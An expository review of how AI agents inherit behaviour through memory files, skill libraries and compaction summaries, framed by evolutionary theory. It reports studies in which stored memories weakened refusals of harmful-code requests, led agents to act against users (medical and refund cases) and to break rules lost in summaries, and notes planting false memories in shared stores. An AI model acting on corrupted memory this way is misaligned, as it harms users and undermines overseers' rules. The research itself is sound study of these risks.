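# Persistent memory, skill libraries and continual learning as channels of inheritance between AI agents

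## What inheritance requires, and why a stateless model lacks it

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, to carry out tasks with many steps. Many agents now save notes in a memory file, procedures that worked, or sometimes changes to the model itself, so later copies of an agent start with what earlier copies left behind. This looks like a kind of inheritance, which is one ingredient of evolution by natural selection. Habits could therefore build up and spread among agents without any developer choosing them. Whether they do depends on what the agents keep, and the simplest case is an agent that keeps nothing.

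### How a stateless model works

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and in most deployments stay fixed afterwards. The model takes in a text and gives a probability for every word fragment that could come next. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's output depends only on its weights and this text. The text's maximum length is called the context window. The text usually starts with the developer's instructions (the system prompt), followed by the user's request and a running record of the agent's commands and their results. The software that assembles the text, runs the tools and controls the loop is called the harness. *Phronix* (2026) points out that the agent has to reconstruct from scratch anything the harness leaves out of the text.

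An instance is one running copy of an agent, and a session is one stretch of its work. When the session ends, the harness discards the text, and the weights hold no trace of it. If the next session starts from the same weights and instructions with nothing added, the deployment is stateless. For example, developers send requests to the Claude models through an interface called the Messages API. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes it as stateless, so the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request. Apparent memory within a chat is therefore mostly old text that software sends back to the model. The developer can even write the earlier replies attributed to Claude. A trial feature does keep the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request.

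A provider can run many instances of one model at once, and they do not all behave alike, because they get different tasks and the random draws differ even when the tasks are the same. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, describe a similar effect in fruit flies, whose left and right sides carry different numbers of large hairs although both sides have the same genes and grew in the same vial. Chance events in cell division cause the difference. Similarly, two instances given the same request can diverge when one early draw sends one of them down another path. A stateless deployment does not save these differences in behavior. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, treat this lack of continuity as one of three recurrent weaknesses of an unaided model, and external memory as its remedy.

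### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether a population can evolve by natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations. While all three hold, the population will change.

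Inheritance does not require genes. Lewontin was explicit that the correlation between parent and offspring could equally arise from cultural inheritance, and that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. A text file can therefore transmit traits, as a chromosome does, if it makes descendants resemble their source.

The third principle is too strict because it requires reproductive success itself to be heritable. As Godfrey-Smith (2007) observes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, a heritable trait is enough. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring in this generation and height runs in families, but height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation. Average height still rises from this generation to the next. Lewontin's own later wording requires only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait.

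Each condition can be missing while the others hold. Stateless instances show variation without heredity. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that spreads by copying its own weights file replicates but does not evolve, because exact copies introduce no variation. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) similarly criticizes AI in general, noting that many systems are single monolithic models that cannot generate heritable variation.

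*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compares populations of agents with and without selection. Each population had twenty agents, which solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents had no memory, used the same fixed model and differed only in their system prompts. In one condition, the experimenters replaced two random agents each round with altered copies of randomly chosen prompts, which gives variation and heredity but no selection. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but across ten runs this rise could not be distinguished from chance. In another condition, agents paid for every token (word fragment) they produced, and those that went bankrupt were replaced with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the payment rule did not involve accuracy. Because the experimenters built in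 the copying, the result is little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. It does show that a model with fixed weights and no memory can take part in evolution once its instructions pass from one agent to another with changes.

### Ten agents and one habit

Heritability puts a number on the resemblance between parent and offspring. Bourrat (2022), in *Unifying heritability in evolutionary theory*, sets out two technical definitions. One of them compares genetic with total variation and so presupposes something like genes. The other, which Godfrey-Smith also uses, needs no theory of how the trait travels: plot each offspring's trait against its parent's, draw the best straight line and take its slope. For a trait Z in the parent and Z′ in its offspring (averaged, if there are several),

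heritability = Cov(Z′, Z) / Var(Z).

Suppose ten instances of a coding agent have come to differ in one habit during long sessions. Five run the project's tests before handing over their work, and five skip them. If running the tests scores 1 and skipping them scores 0, the variance is 0.25. Each instance has one successor, whose score is the share of tasks on which it runs the tests. Because the original ten can score only 1 or 0, the slope is the difference between the average score of the testers' successors and that of the skippers' successors. The figures below are invented for illustration.

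| What the successor starts from | Successors of testers run tests | Successors of skippers run tests | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same weights and instructions | 30% of tasks | 30% of tasks | 0 |
| A copy of the parent's memory file, in view on every task | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| The same copy, in view on half the tasks | 62.5% | 17.5% | 0.45 |

In the stateless case, every successor shows the behavior at the rate set by its training and instructions, here 30%, even though the parents differed as much as possible. With the copied file, the covariance is 0.225 and the slope is 0.90. The slope stays below 1 because agents do not always follow their notes. The last row uses the same file, but heritability halves because the harness shows the model the file only half the time. Heritability here therefore depends on the model, file and harness together, and a developer can change it without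 editing the notes.

A high slope can be misleading, since successors may resemble their parents because both work in the same environment. If the five testers all worked on projects whose documentation requires tests, and their successors took over the projects but received no notes, the slope would be high even though the agents passed nothing on. Bourrat therefore wants a definition of heritability to separate the causes of resemblance. This is easier to check in agents than in animals, because a researcher can give the copied file to a fresh instance on an unrelated project and see whether it shows the same habit.

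A population also may not change even when a trait is heritable and favours reproduction. Godfrey-Smith describes a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals have a heritability of 0.74 and those with higher values leave more offspring, yet the population stays the same. Offspring tend to score somewhat lower than their parents, which cancels the reproductive advantage. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, separates these two effects. Something similar could happen in agents if each copy partly reverts to the habits the model learned in training.

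### What counts as the individual

The example assumed that agents are the things that vary and reproduce. There are at least three candidates, and the same events can look different depending on which one we choose.

One case is a single agent that continues over many sessions, each the parent of the next. An assistant with a memory file is the ordinary example. Its line of descent does not branch, so it can continue or stop but cannot outbreed another line. If a company keeps five such agents and shuts down five others, the mix of habits changes, but no agent has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling and treats it as at most a fragment of natural selection.

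A copied agent fits the biological picture better. Someone duplicates an agent together with its memory, the copies diverge, and those that do well may be copied again. This creates branching lineages, some of which can branch more than others.

The individual may also be much smaller than an agent, such as a single stored note or skill. A note reproduces when it appears in another memory file, and the agents are its environment. Lewontin's essay, which is largely about such changes of level, gives an example from the fungus *Aspergillus*. A variant particle outside the cell nucleus displaces the normal particle wherever the two occur together, yet a fungus that carries only the variant dies. Selection therefore favours the variant among particles but opposes it among fungi. A note could likewise spread through many files while making the agents that hold it worse at their work.

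### Development and evolution

An agent that rewrites its memory file every evening may behave quite differently after a hundred sessions, but that alone is closer to growing up than to evolving in Darwin's sense. Levins and Lewontin distinguish transformational change, in which each member of a group changes during its own history, from variational change, the kind Darwin's theory describes, in which members differ from one another and the proportions of the types shift. Their example of transformational change is the population of stars, which evolves because every star goes through the same life history.

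By this standard, an agent that learns to run the tests has developed, and so have a thousand agents that each learn it separately. Evolution begins when agents that run the tests become more common because others copy them more often. Whether a change counts as development or evolution also depends on which unit is treated as the individual. When a single agent rewrites its file each evening, some notes may survive and be reused in new notes while others drop out, which could be variational change at the level of notes.

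Stateless products also change, but more slowly, when a developer edits the instructions given to every new instance or trains a successor model. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, applies the same distinction, treating one model's training run as development and whole trained models and their successors as the lineages that could evolve. Companies reuse weights, architecture, data or training recipes in successors, and build on the models that do well. What a model learned in one session can reach a later model, since text that models write ends up in training data. But this takes a new training run, and people choose what goes into it. Dalla Riva presents the evolutionary reading as conditional, and considers its assumptions more plausible for small laboratory models than for the commercial market.

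### Routes of transmission

Biologists classify inheritance by its direction. In vertical transmission, traits pass from parent to offspring. In horizontal transmission, they pass between members of the same generation, and in oblique transmission, from older individuals who are not the parents. The agent framework OurArk is designed to allow both vertical and horizontal transmission. According to *Code Is the Body* (2026), a new OurArk agent starts as a one-time copy of its parent's software. It may later ask that parent for recent changes and adopt one after its own tests and review. It may also take a published skill from any agent it trusts.

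Horizontal transfer between agents weakens the link between an agent's success and the spread of its traits. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that when AI improvements pass freely between lineages, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection has less effect. They also stress that populations meet Lewontin's conditions to varying degrees, which leaves open whether a given outcome counts as Darwinian. Their point about tangling holds if the agents are the individuals, but if stored skills are the individuals, passing between unrelated agents is how they reproduce.

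Inheritance between agents is also often Lamarckian, meaning that traits acquired in life pass to offspring. A blacksmith's children do not inherit his strong arms, to use the example from *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026), but an agent's next instance can read a lesson once it is written to storage. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same comparison and adds that inherited memories arrive undiluted. This is true when a snapshot is copied whole, but many harnesses summarise and trim memory, so the loss at each step is worth measuring.

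Lamarckian inheritance does not rule out selection. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, though he allows that selection explains less when variation already points in a useful direction. Lamarckian inheritance does change how fast a population adapts. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a purely Darwinian population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour is rare at the start, because selection can only multiply what already exists. When individuals learn and pass on what they learned, the time to adapt no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was at the start.

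### Four questions for each channel

Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give a working definition of heritable memory as memory that lasts long enough for an agent to reload it, shapes behaviour, and can reach future agents, sessions or versions. A memory could meet all three conditions and still spread no faster than its rivals. For memory files, skill libraries, shared stores and weight updates, we therefore need to ask whether each condition is met and, as a fourth question, how many copies are made.

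1. What varies? Agents with identical files have nothing to select among, and random differences between sessions count only if something records them.
2. How faithfully does the difference pass on? The slope measures this, once the effects of a shared environment are out of the way.
3. Does it change behaviour? A file can pass down a hundred generations intact while no agent acts on it.
4. Does it change how many copies come to exist, and how soon? Timing counts as well as number. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but one type does so after a day and the other after two. The fast type doubles daily, the slow type grows by a factor of about 1.41, and the fast type takes over.

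## Memory an agent writes for its own later sessions

The most direct way to give a stateless model memory across sessions is to let it write notes and show it those notes in the next session. Several widely used products now do this by default, so two people using the same model may get different behaviour because their assistants have saved different notes.

### From one session to the next

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because it keeps its notes as plain text files on the user's computer. Suppose a user tells it to install software packages with pnpm instead of npm, a more common program. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes what happens to such a correction.

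The model first judges whether a piece of information would be useful in a future conversation. It saves facts about the user, corrections, approaches the user has confirmed, project decisions and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker. It leaves out anything it could work out from the code. The saved notes therefore contain mostly information a new instance could not discover alone, and this information makes one agent's successors differ from another's.

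The model saves a user's correction as a short note, which includes the reason for the correction or the situation in which the user gave it only if the model writes them down. Claude Code keeps the notes but deletes the full transcript of a session after a set period, so there may eventually be no record of where a note came from.

The notes go into a folder tied to one code repository (a project's files and their history). Each note has its own file, and an index describes each file in one line. At the start of every session, the harness shows the model the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is reached first. The model opens individual files when it needs them. Index lines past the limit stay on disk, but the harness does not show them to the model.

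Anthropic describes the notes as context rather than enforced configuration, so the agent may still use npm. If the user corrects the agent again, it can make the note more specific, and the next session starts from the revised version.

### Saved notes, searches and editable files

Chat assistants run the same cycle, but users see less of it. Until August 2026, Claude summarised conversations after they ended. Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude would instead save separate topics during the chat and let users read, edit or delete each one. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not save topics such as health or religion unless the user allows it, and never saves government ID numbers.

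The older version of ChatGPT's memory keeps a list of individual items, each of which stays the same until someone changes it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the newer version continually updates a broader summary that can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. These automatic updates can lose or alter an item even if no one has edited it.

Both products can also search old conversations. Claude runs this search visibly, usually because the user has asked what they discussed before. Search returns the original wording, so no summary can distort it, but a past conversation has no influence until a search finds it.

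Developers who build their own agents can give the model files to manage. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lists six operations that let the model view, create, rename and delete files, and replace or insert text in them. The developer's software carries out these operations and stores the files. Anthropic's system adds an instruction telling the model to check its memory folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment. For long software projects, the company recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a checklist of features, which give later sessions a plan as well as facts. It recommends that each later session read both at the start and update the log before it ends.

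| Design | What it keeps | Where copying can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | Short statements drawn from a chat | The model drops context when it writes the note |
| Search over past chats | The original conversation | The search misses it or never runs |
| Files the agent edits | Whatever the agent last wrote | Each rewrite can add, change or delete something |

Files that an agent edits over many sessions collect duplicates and contradictions. A trial feature described in Anthropic's *Dreams* has Claude read an existing memory and transcripts of past sessions, then write a new memory that merges duplicates and replaces outdated entries. The old version stays intact, so a developer can compare the two and see what the new one left out.

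Deleting a conversation in Claude does not remove the memories that came from it, and the same is true of ChatGPT's saved memories.

### Agents imitate their own records

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether stored records in an agent's context change what it does. They used three agents: one answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent stored past tasks together with its answers. When a new task arrived, the harness retrieved the one to four most similar stored records and showed them to the model as examples. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

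The more similar a new task was to a retrieved one, the more similar the agent's output was to the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and found the same pattern with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In terms of the earlier ten-agent example, the slope between parent and offspring is steep when their tasks are alike.

Agents copy mistakes in the same way. The driving agent succeeded on 40.5% of tasks with a fixed memory of 180 good examples, but on 32.5% when it stored every attempt, good or bad. To check the cause, the researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's old answers with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and the improvement grew during the run for the agent that stored everything. That agent had been basing new answers on flawed old ones, then storing the new flawed answers too.

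Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether accumulated memory also affects safety. The first of their three memory experiments used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent had completed three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, the researchers put its strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful code. It refused 54.4% of these requests, down from 99.4% without memory, and the share that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

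The result is surprising because the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. Its cause is unclear, though, because the comparison agent had no memory. These particular strategies may have weakened the refusals, or any long stretch of coding advice might have. Giving the agent unrelated notes of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. When Shao and colleagues told the model to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals recovered only to 66.9%.

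In the second experiment, the researchers wrote the records themselves for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the record favoured reassurance, and an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Across seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents followed the record against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without memory, no model acted against those interests in any case. This is strong evidence that a skewed record can change what an agent does, but because the researchers created the skew, the rate does not measure how often agents acquire such records in ordinary work.

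The third experiment comes closer to that. A customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct served simulated users for 100 rounds, building up its own memory, and the researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. The exact timing means little, since there was one run and only ten test requests. But the events followed the sequence that inheritance requires, in which something happened by chance in one session, the agent recorded it, and it behaved differently in later sessions.

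### Preferences that become standing orders

A note can also change meaning when an agent stores it. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when personal preferences carry over into unrelated tasks in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. In one example, a user likes to skim novels, and the agent later chooses a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one when merging a large product catalogue.

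They built 105 such scenarios and ran each with no memory, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. They then measured the share of important settings that moved from the no-memory choice to a worse one. Across eight models, this share ranged from 38% to 83% with the memories that showed a trait, and from 5% to 12% with the neutral ones. The neutral memories had the same length and format, so most of the effect must come from what the memories contained. A similar control would help interpret the fall in refusals in SE-Agent.

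In that test the model saw the full memory and could have noticed that the preference concerned novels. The researchers also passed the preferences through three memory frameworks, software packages that decide what to store and when to retrieve it. These often removed the personal context and stored the preference as a general directive. A remark about reading habits might become an instruction to be quick. Such errors make the stored preference broader than the original. A broader note may also match more tasks, so the agent would read it more often than an accurate one.

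Dabas and colleagues used a language model to scan 6,062 tools from a public registry of software that agents can call. It flagged 608, or 10%, as having settings open to this kind of drift, such as a choice between making a code project private or public. They then tried to cause drift in samples of the tools, using GPT-5.2, and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others. The scan therefore counts tools where a misapplied preference could do damage, not preferences that have already become fixed in an agent's memory.

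The scenarios are also a worst case, because the researchers refined each one over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. How often drift happens to ordinary users is still unknown. When the researchers swapped in memories written for a different scenario, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still above the 7% seen with neutral memories.

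### Rules that summaries leave out

Memory systems that condense their contents face another problem, which has been measured best within single sessions. When the text of a long session approaches the model's limit, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The later part of the session then inherits only what the summary contains, much as a new session inherits from its notes. Some harnesses also use the previous summary to make each new one. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces the compaction prompt of the agent program OpenClaw, which supplies the previous summary and the new conversation, with an instruction to prune stale details.

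In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three rules against cheating that agents received at the start of a long programming task. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Once a rule was gone, nothing in the context could bring it back. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT models summarized often and dropped more rules, so some of the rise may reflect which models produced the later summaries.

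Summaries of real work did better. In 44 coding sessions between people and Claude Code, the next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given. If every later summary kept 81% of what reached it, 12% would remain after ten summaries (0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12). The true decline is probably slower, because a constraint that survives one summary is more likely to survive the next. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that only about 17% of user constraints survived, though it tested mostly open-weight models on artificially shortened histories.

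The losses were also uneven. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue, which rarely includes prohibitions. An agent can also recover its goal from the half-finished program, but a rule against touching some file may exist only in the conversation.

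Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how such losses affect behaviour. Each agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did some harmless work, and then got a request that would break the rule. The study covers 1,323 episodes with seven models under seven conditions, 189 of them with ordinary compaction. When the rule was visible, no model broke it. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The summaries were deliberately short. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88% and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

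Two further tests support the view that the missing rule was the cause. In the first, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when the researcher removed it from a summary by hand, and in none when the researcher put it back. In the second, one model wrote the summary and a different one acted on it. Agents working from GLM's summaries broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time, but GLM broke them 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. How faithfully a rule is passed on therefore depends largely on which model writes the summary.

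After compaction, violations increased most for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. They rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for norms that models already learn in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. When the record fails to preserve a rule, a successor tends to fall back on its training, and this kind of reversion can cancel a reproductive advantage.

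Developers can prevent much of this loss by having the harness preserve some text exactly and summarize the rest. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserved, but a 45-point rise when it was a memory entry. Copying the rule back in after each compaction also brought violations down to zero, and took about 47 tokens. Claude Code similarly rereads a project's main user-written instruction file from disk after compaction.

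### One line of descent

Through private memory, agents therefore acquire lasting differences in use that change their behaviour, although with uneven fidelity. These differences mostly do not affect how many copies are made. A habit that makes one user's assistant more useful may lead that user to open more sessions, but those sessions continue the same lineage rather than starting a new one.

Inheritance can branch somewhat even when an agent writes only for its own later sessions. Several Claude Code sessions can work on separate copies of the same repository at once, all reading and writing one set of notes. Whatever one session saves becomes available to the others, so they resemble one agent working in parallel more than a family of competing agents. The notes stay on one computer unless someone moves them.

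Copying memories more widely requires a further step. Claude's users can export their memory and import memories from other companies' assistants, although the feature is experimental. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how developers can attach one store to many agents. An outsider who plants a false memory in a shared store can then influence more agents. If a ChatGPT user's settings allow it, OpenAI may also use remembered information from a personal account to improve its models. This route is slower, but it could carry a trace of one user's memory to everyone who uses those models.

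All three of Lewontin's conditions can hold inside a single agent's memory if we count each record, rather than the agent, as the individual. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the agent used a retrieved record as the pattern for a new answer, which it could then store as a new record. The new record resembled the old one, so the old one had in effect reproduced. Records that the harness retrieved more often had more chances to reproduce. The researchers also tried deleting records that the harness seldom retrieved, which cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 and left its accuracy at 39%.

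## Skill libraries, from Voyager to portable skill files

Memory notes mostly record facts and preferences. An agent can also save a procedure that worked, as a program or a list of steps, and reuse it on similar tasks. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced an early library of such skills, built by an agent that plays the video game Minecraft.

### How Voyager learns a skill

Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials and make tools, and better tools let them gather better materials. Voyager played by having GPT-4 write short programs that controlled the game character, without any change to GPT-4's weights.

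An automatic curriculum chose the tasks. The harness showed GPT-4 the character's inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures, then asked for a next task that was new but not too hard. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task, and the harness ran it and returned any game messages or code errors so GPT-4 could try again. GPT-4 once tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in the game, and crafted a wooden axe after seeing the error.

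A second copy of GPT-4 acted as a critic. It looked at the task and the character's state, decided whether the program had succeeded, and suggested a fix if it had not. Voyager added a program to its library only if the critic approved it. If no program had passed after four rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

The library indexed each program by a short description, which another model converted into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a new task arrived, the harness found the five skills whose descriptions best matched a rough plan for the task and showed them to GPT-4. New programs could call old ones, so a program for making a complex tool could reuse one that made a simpler part. GPT-4's instructions were to write general functions that later programs could build on.

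Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It made wooden tools 15.3 times faster and iron tools 6.4 times faster than AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program that the researchers adapted to the game.

The library accounts for only part of this lead. Without it, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about as quickly but needed 29 rounds instead of 21 to make iron tools. Only the full version made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. Other components mattered more early on. Replacing the curriculum with random tasks cut the number of items found by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%. The library helped most later in the game, when tasks built on earlier work and the version without it stopped making progress.

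### Giving the library to another agent

The researchers then emptied the character's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four tasks that Voyager had not seen, such as making a compass. Each agent had three attempts at each task.

| Agent | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 12 |
| Voyager without its library | 11 |
| AutoGPT | 0 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 |

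The library mainly saved time for Voyager, which averaged 18 to 21 rounds per task with it and 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT never succeeded without the library but sometimes did with it. AutoGPT had no curriculum or critic of its own, so it gained an ability that another agent had acquired through experience. This is an early and unusually clear case of inheritance between agents, both horizontal and Lamarckian.

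The test was small. If the library made no difference, all four of AutoGPT's successes would still come in runs with the library about 5% of the time. The researchers also copied the library themselves, so the result shows that a skill can pass between agents but not that better skills get copied more often.

### Skills as folders

Newer skills are more portable than Voyager's programs, which worked only in Minecraft. *SkillSieve* (2026) describes the usual format as a folder with a text file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also contain scripts. An agent can read the description first and open the rest only when the skill seems relevant. Any compatible agent that can read text and run commands can use the folder, whatever model it runs on.

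Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, carried out a larger version of the AutoGPT test. Their agents started with no skills and practised on training tasks. One component collected lessons from their successes and failures, another used these lessons to write or edit one skill at a time, and the system kept an edit only if it raised the score on a separate set of tasks. The researchers then gave skills developed by one model to other models. These are the scores on spreadsheet tasks:

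| Model using the skills | No skills | Its own skills | Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills from Qwen-3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% | 33.6% | 25.0% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3% | 68.0% | 37.1% | 72.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5% | 76.6% | 18.1% | 63.4% |

Two of the three models did better with skills from Qwen-3.6-27B than with their own. Skills from the much smaller Qwen-3.5-4B hurt the performance of the two stronger models. These skills contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line, which kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. They also added redundant checks that could use up Gemini's allowed steps.

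Small models sometimes write useful skills, however. On a set of mathematics problems, skills from Qwen-3.5-4B raised Gemma's score from 33.9% to 73.1%, compared with 56.7% when Gemma used its own skills. On questions about long documents, the small model's skills slightly lowered its own score but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. According to Tang and colleagues, the larger model could follow search instructions that the small one had written but failed to carry out.

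An exact copy of a skill can therefore produce quite different behaviour in the agent that receives it. Skills would probably transfer less reliably in ordinary use than in the experiment, because the researchers put the full text of the skills in the model's instructions. An agent with a large library would first have to find the right skill.

### Rewriting skills after failure

Voyager added skills but did not revise old ones. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both by repeatedly reading from the library and writing back to it.

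For each task, a router chooses the skill it predicts will help most. If no skill fits, the system can write a new one. The model uses the skill to answer, and a judge compares the answer with the correct one. The system then updates the skill's utility, the share of its uses that led to a correct answer.

After a wrong answer, a model reads the record of the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites its instructions or code. If the skill has failed too often, the system instead restructures it or writes a different one. The system then invents a test case, runs the new version on it and restores the old version if the new one fails.

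The researchers tested the system with Gemini 3.1 Flash on GAIA, a set of practical questions that often require web browsing, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. They compared it with a version that could retrieve and use skills but not improve them.

| Test | Without skill improvement | With skill improvement | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 65 questions | 52.3% | 66.0% | 13.7 | 26.2% |
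| Humanity's Last Exam, 342 questions | 17.9% | 38.7% | 20.8 | 116.2% |

The relative gain on Humanity's Last Exam looks large partly because the starting score was low. On GAIA, the difference is about nine questions. The system never used most of the skills it learned in GAIA training during the test, because the questions had little in common. The GAIA gain must therefore come from a few skills, the general tips that the system also saves, or chance. Skills carried over better on Humanity's Last Exam, where a skill refined on one biology question often helped with others.

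The library grew from five skills to 41 on GAIA and 235 on Humanity's Last Exam. Much of the change resembles development, since a rewritten skill replaces its earlier version, but a new skill derived from a failing one creates a branch. Selection can act when the test determines which rewrites last and when the router picks the skills the agent uses.

### Retiring and breeding skills

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFORGE*, treat a library more explicitly as an evolving population. Their system trains a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, while also changing the skills it uses. Each skill has a fitness score:

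fitness = successful tasks in which the agent had the skill / all tasks in which it had the skill.

A new skill starts on trial and becomes active after ten uses. It becomes stable if its fitness is at least 0.7 after 30 uses. The system retires an active skill if its fitness is below 0.4 after 20 uses (50 for the original skills). A stable skill that starts to fail can return to active status and then be retired.

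Every ten training steps, a different model, Kimi K2.5, rewrites up to five active skills with fitness between 0.4 and 0.7. Its input for each rewrite is the skill and examples of failed tasks. Each rewritten skill joins the library on a trial basis, and the original stays.

One original skill for household tasks had the agent pick up a needed object as soon as it saw one. A rewritten version added a check that the object was in the inventory, and became stable with a fitness of 0.70. Another version had the agent always fetch the object before going to any furniture. This failed when the agent had to find a lamp first, so the version's fitness fell to 0.24 and the system retired it.

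By the end of training, 130 of the 280 surviving skills (46%) descended from rewrites, and some lineages had reached nine generations. Skills varied, passed on much of their content and survived at different rates, but fitter skills were less likely to be rewritten. Among the candidates for rewriting, a skill with fitness 0.4 was twice as likely to be chosen as one with fitness 0.7, and stable skills were not rewritten at all. As a result, mediocre skills had more offspring than good ones, even though good ones lasted longer. This is a sensible way to repair a library, but under natural selection fitter variants tend to have more offspring.

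The full system succeeded on 92.4% of household tasks and 78.4% of shopping tasks, compared with 89.8% and 72.6% when Ge and colleagues turned off all changes to the library. Rewriting contributed only 0.6 and 1.6 points of the difference. Filtering out bad skills before training contributed more, 1.7 and 3.5 points, partly because it also removed training examples that relied on those skills. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smallest differences could be noise.

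A useless skill can also get a high fitness score by appearing alongside useful ones, because the agent receives six skills for each task and all six get the same credit. But when the researchers checked skills by leaving them out one at a time, the results agreed with 93% of the decisions to retire a skill.

A skill that helps one version of an agent can also hold back a later, more capable one. Of the 318 skill retirements that the researchers examined across several training runs, 57% involved skills that had once been stable. In about three quarters of the 318 cases, the skill imposed too rigid an order of steps.

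### Who decides what counts as success?

*EVOSKILL-S1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the comparison with genetics further. In its system, a new skill can have two parents, combining the main strategy of one with an improvement from the other. The system tests several candidates on mathematics or programming problems and keeps those that help most. It also uses the results to train the model that writes the skills, so the source of variation improves too.

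Microsoft's *EvoLib* works without correct answers or outside feedback. It merges similar skills into more general ones and weights each skill by how useful it is now and how much it helps to produce useful knowledge later. This weighting brings EvoLib closer than SkillForge to biological fitness, since a skill gains credit for what its successors achieve. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) reports improvements of 11% to 20% over the same models without the library, and a success rate 10% higher than that of ReasoningBank, an existing memory method, on a set of planning tasks.

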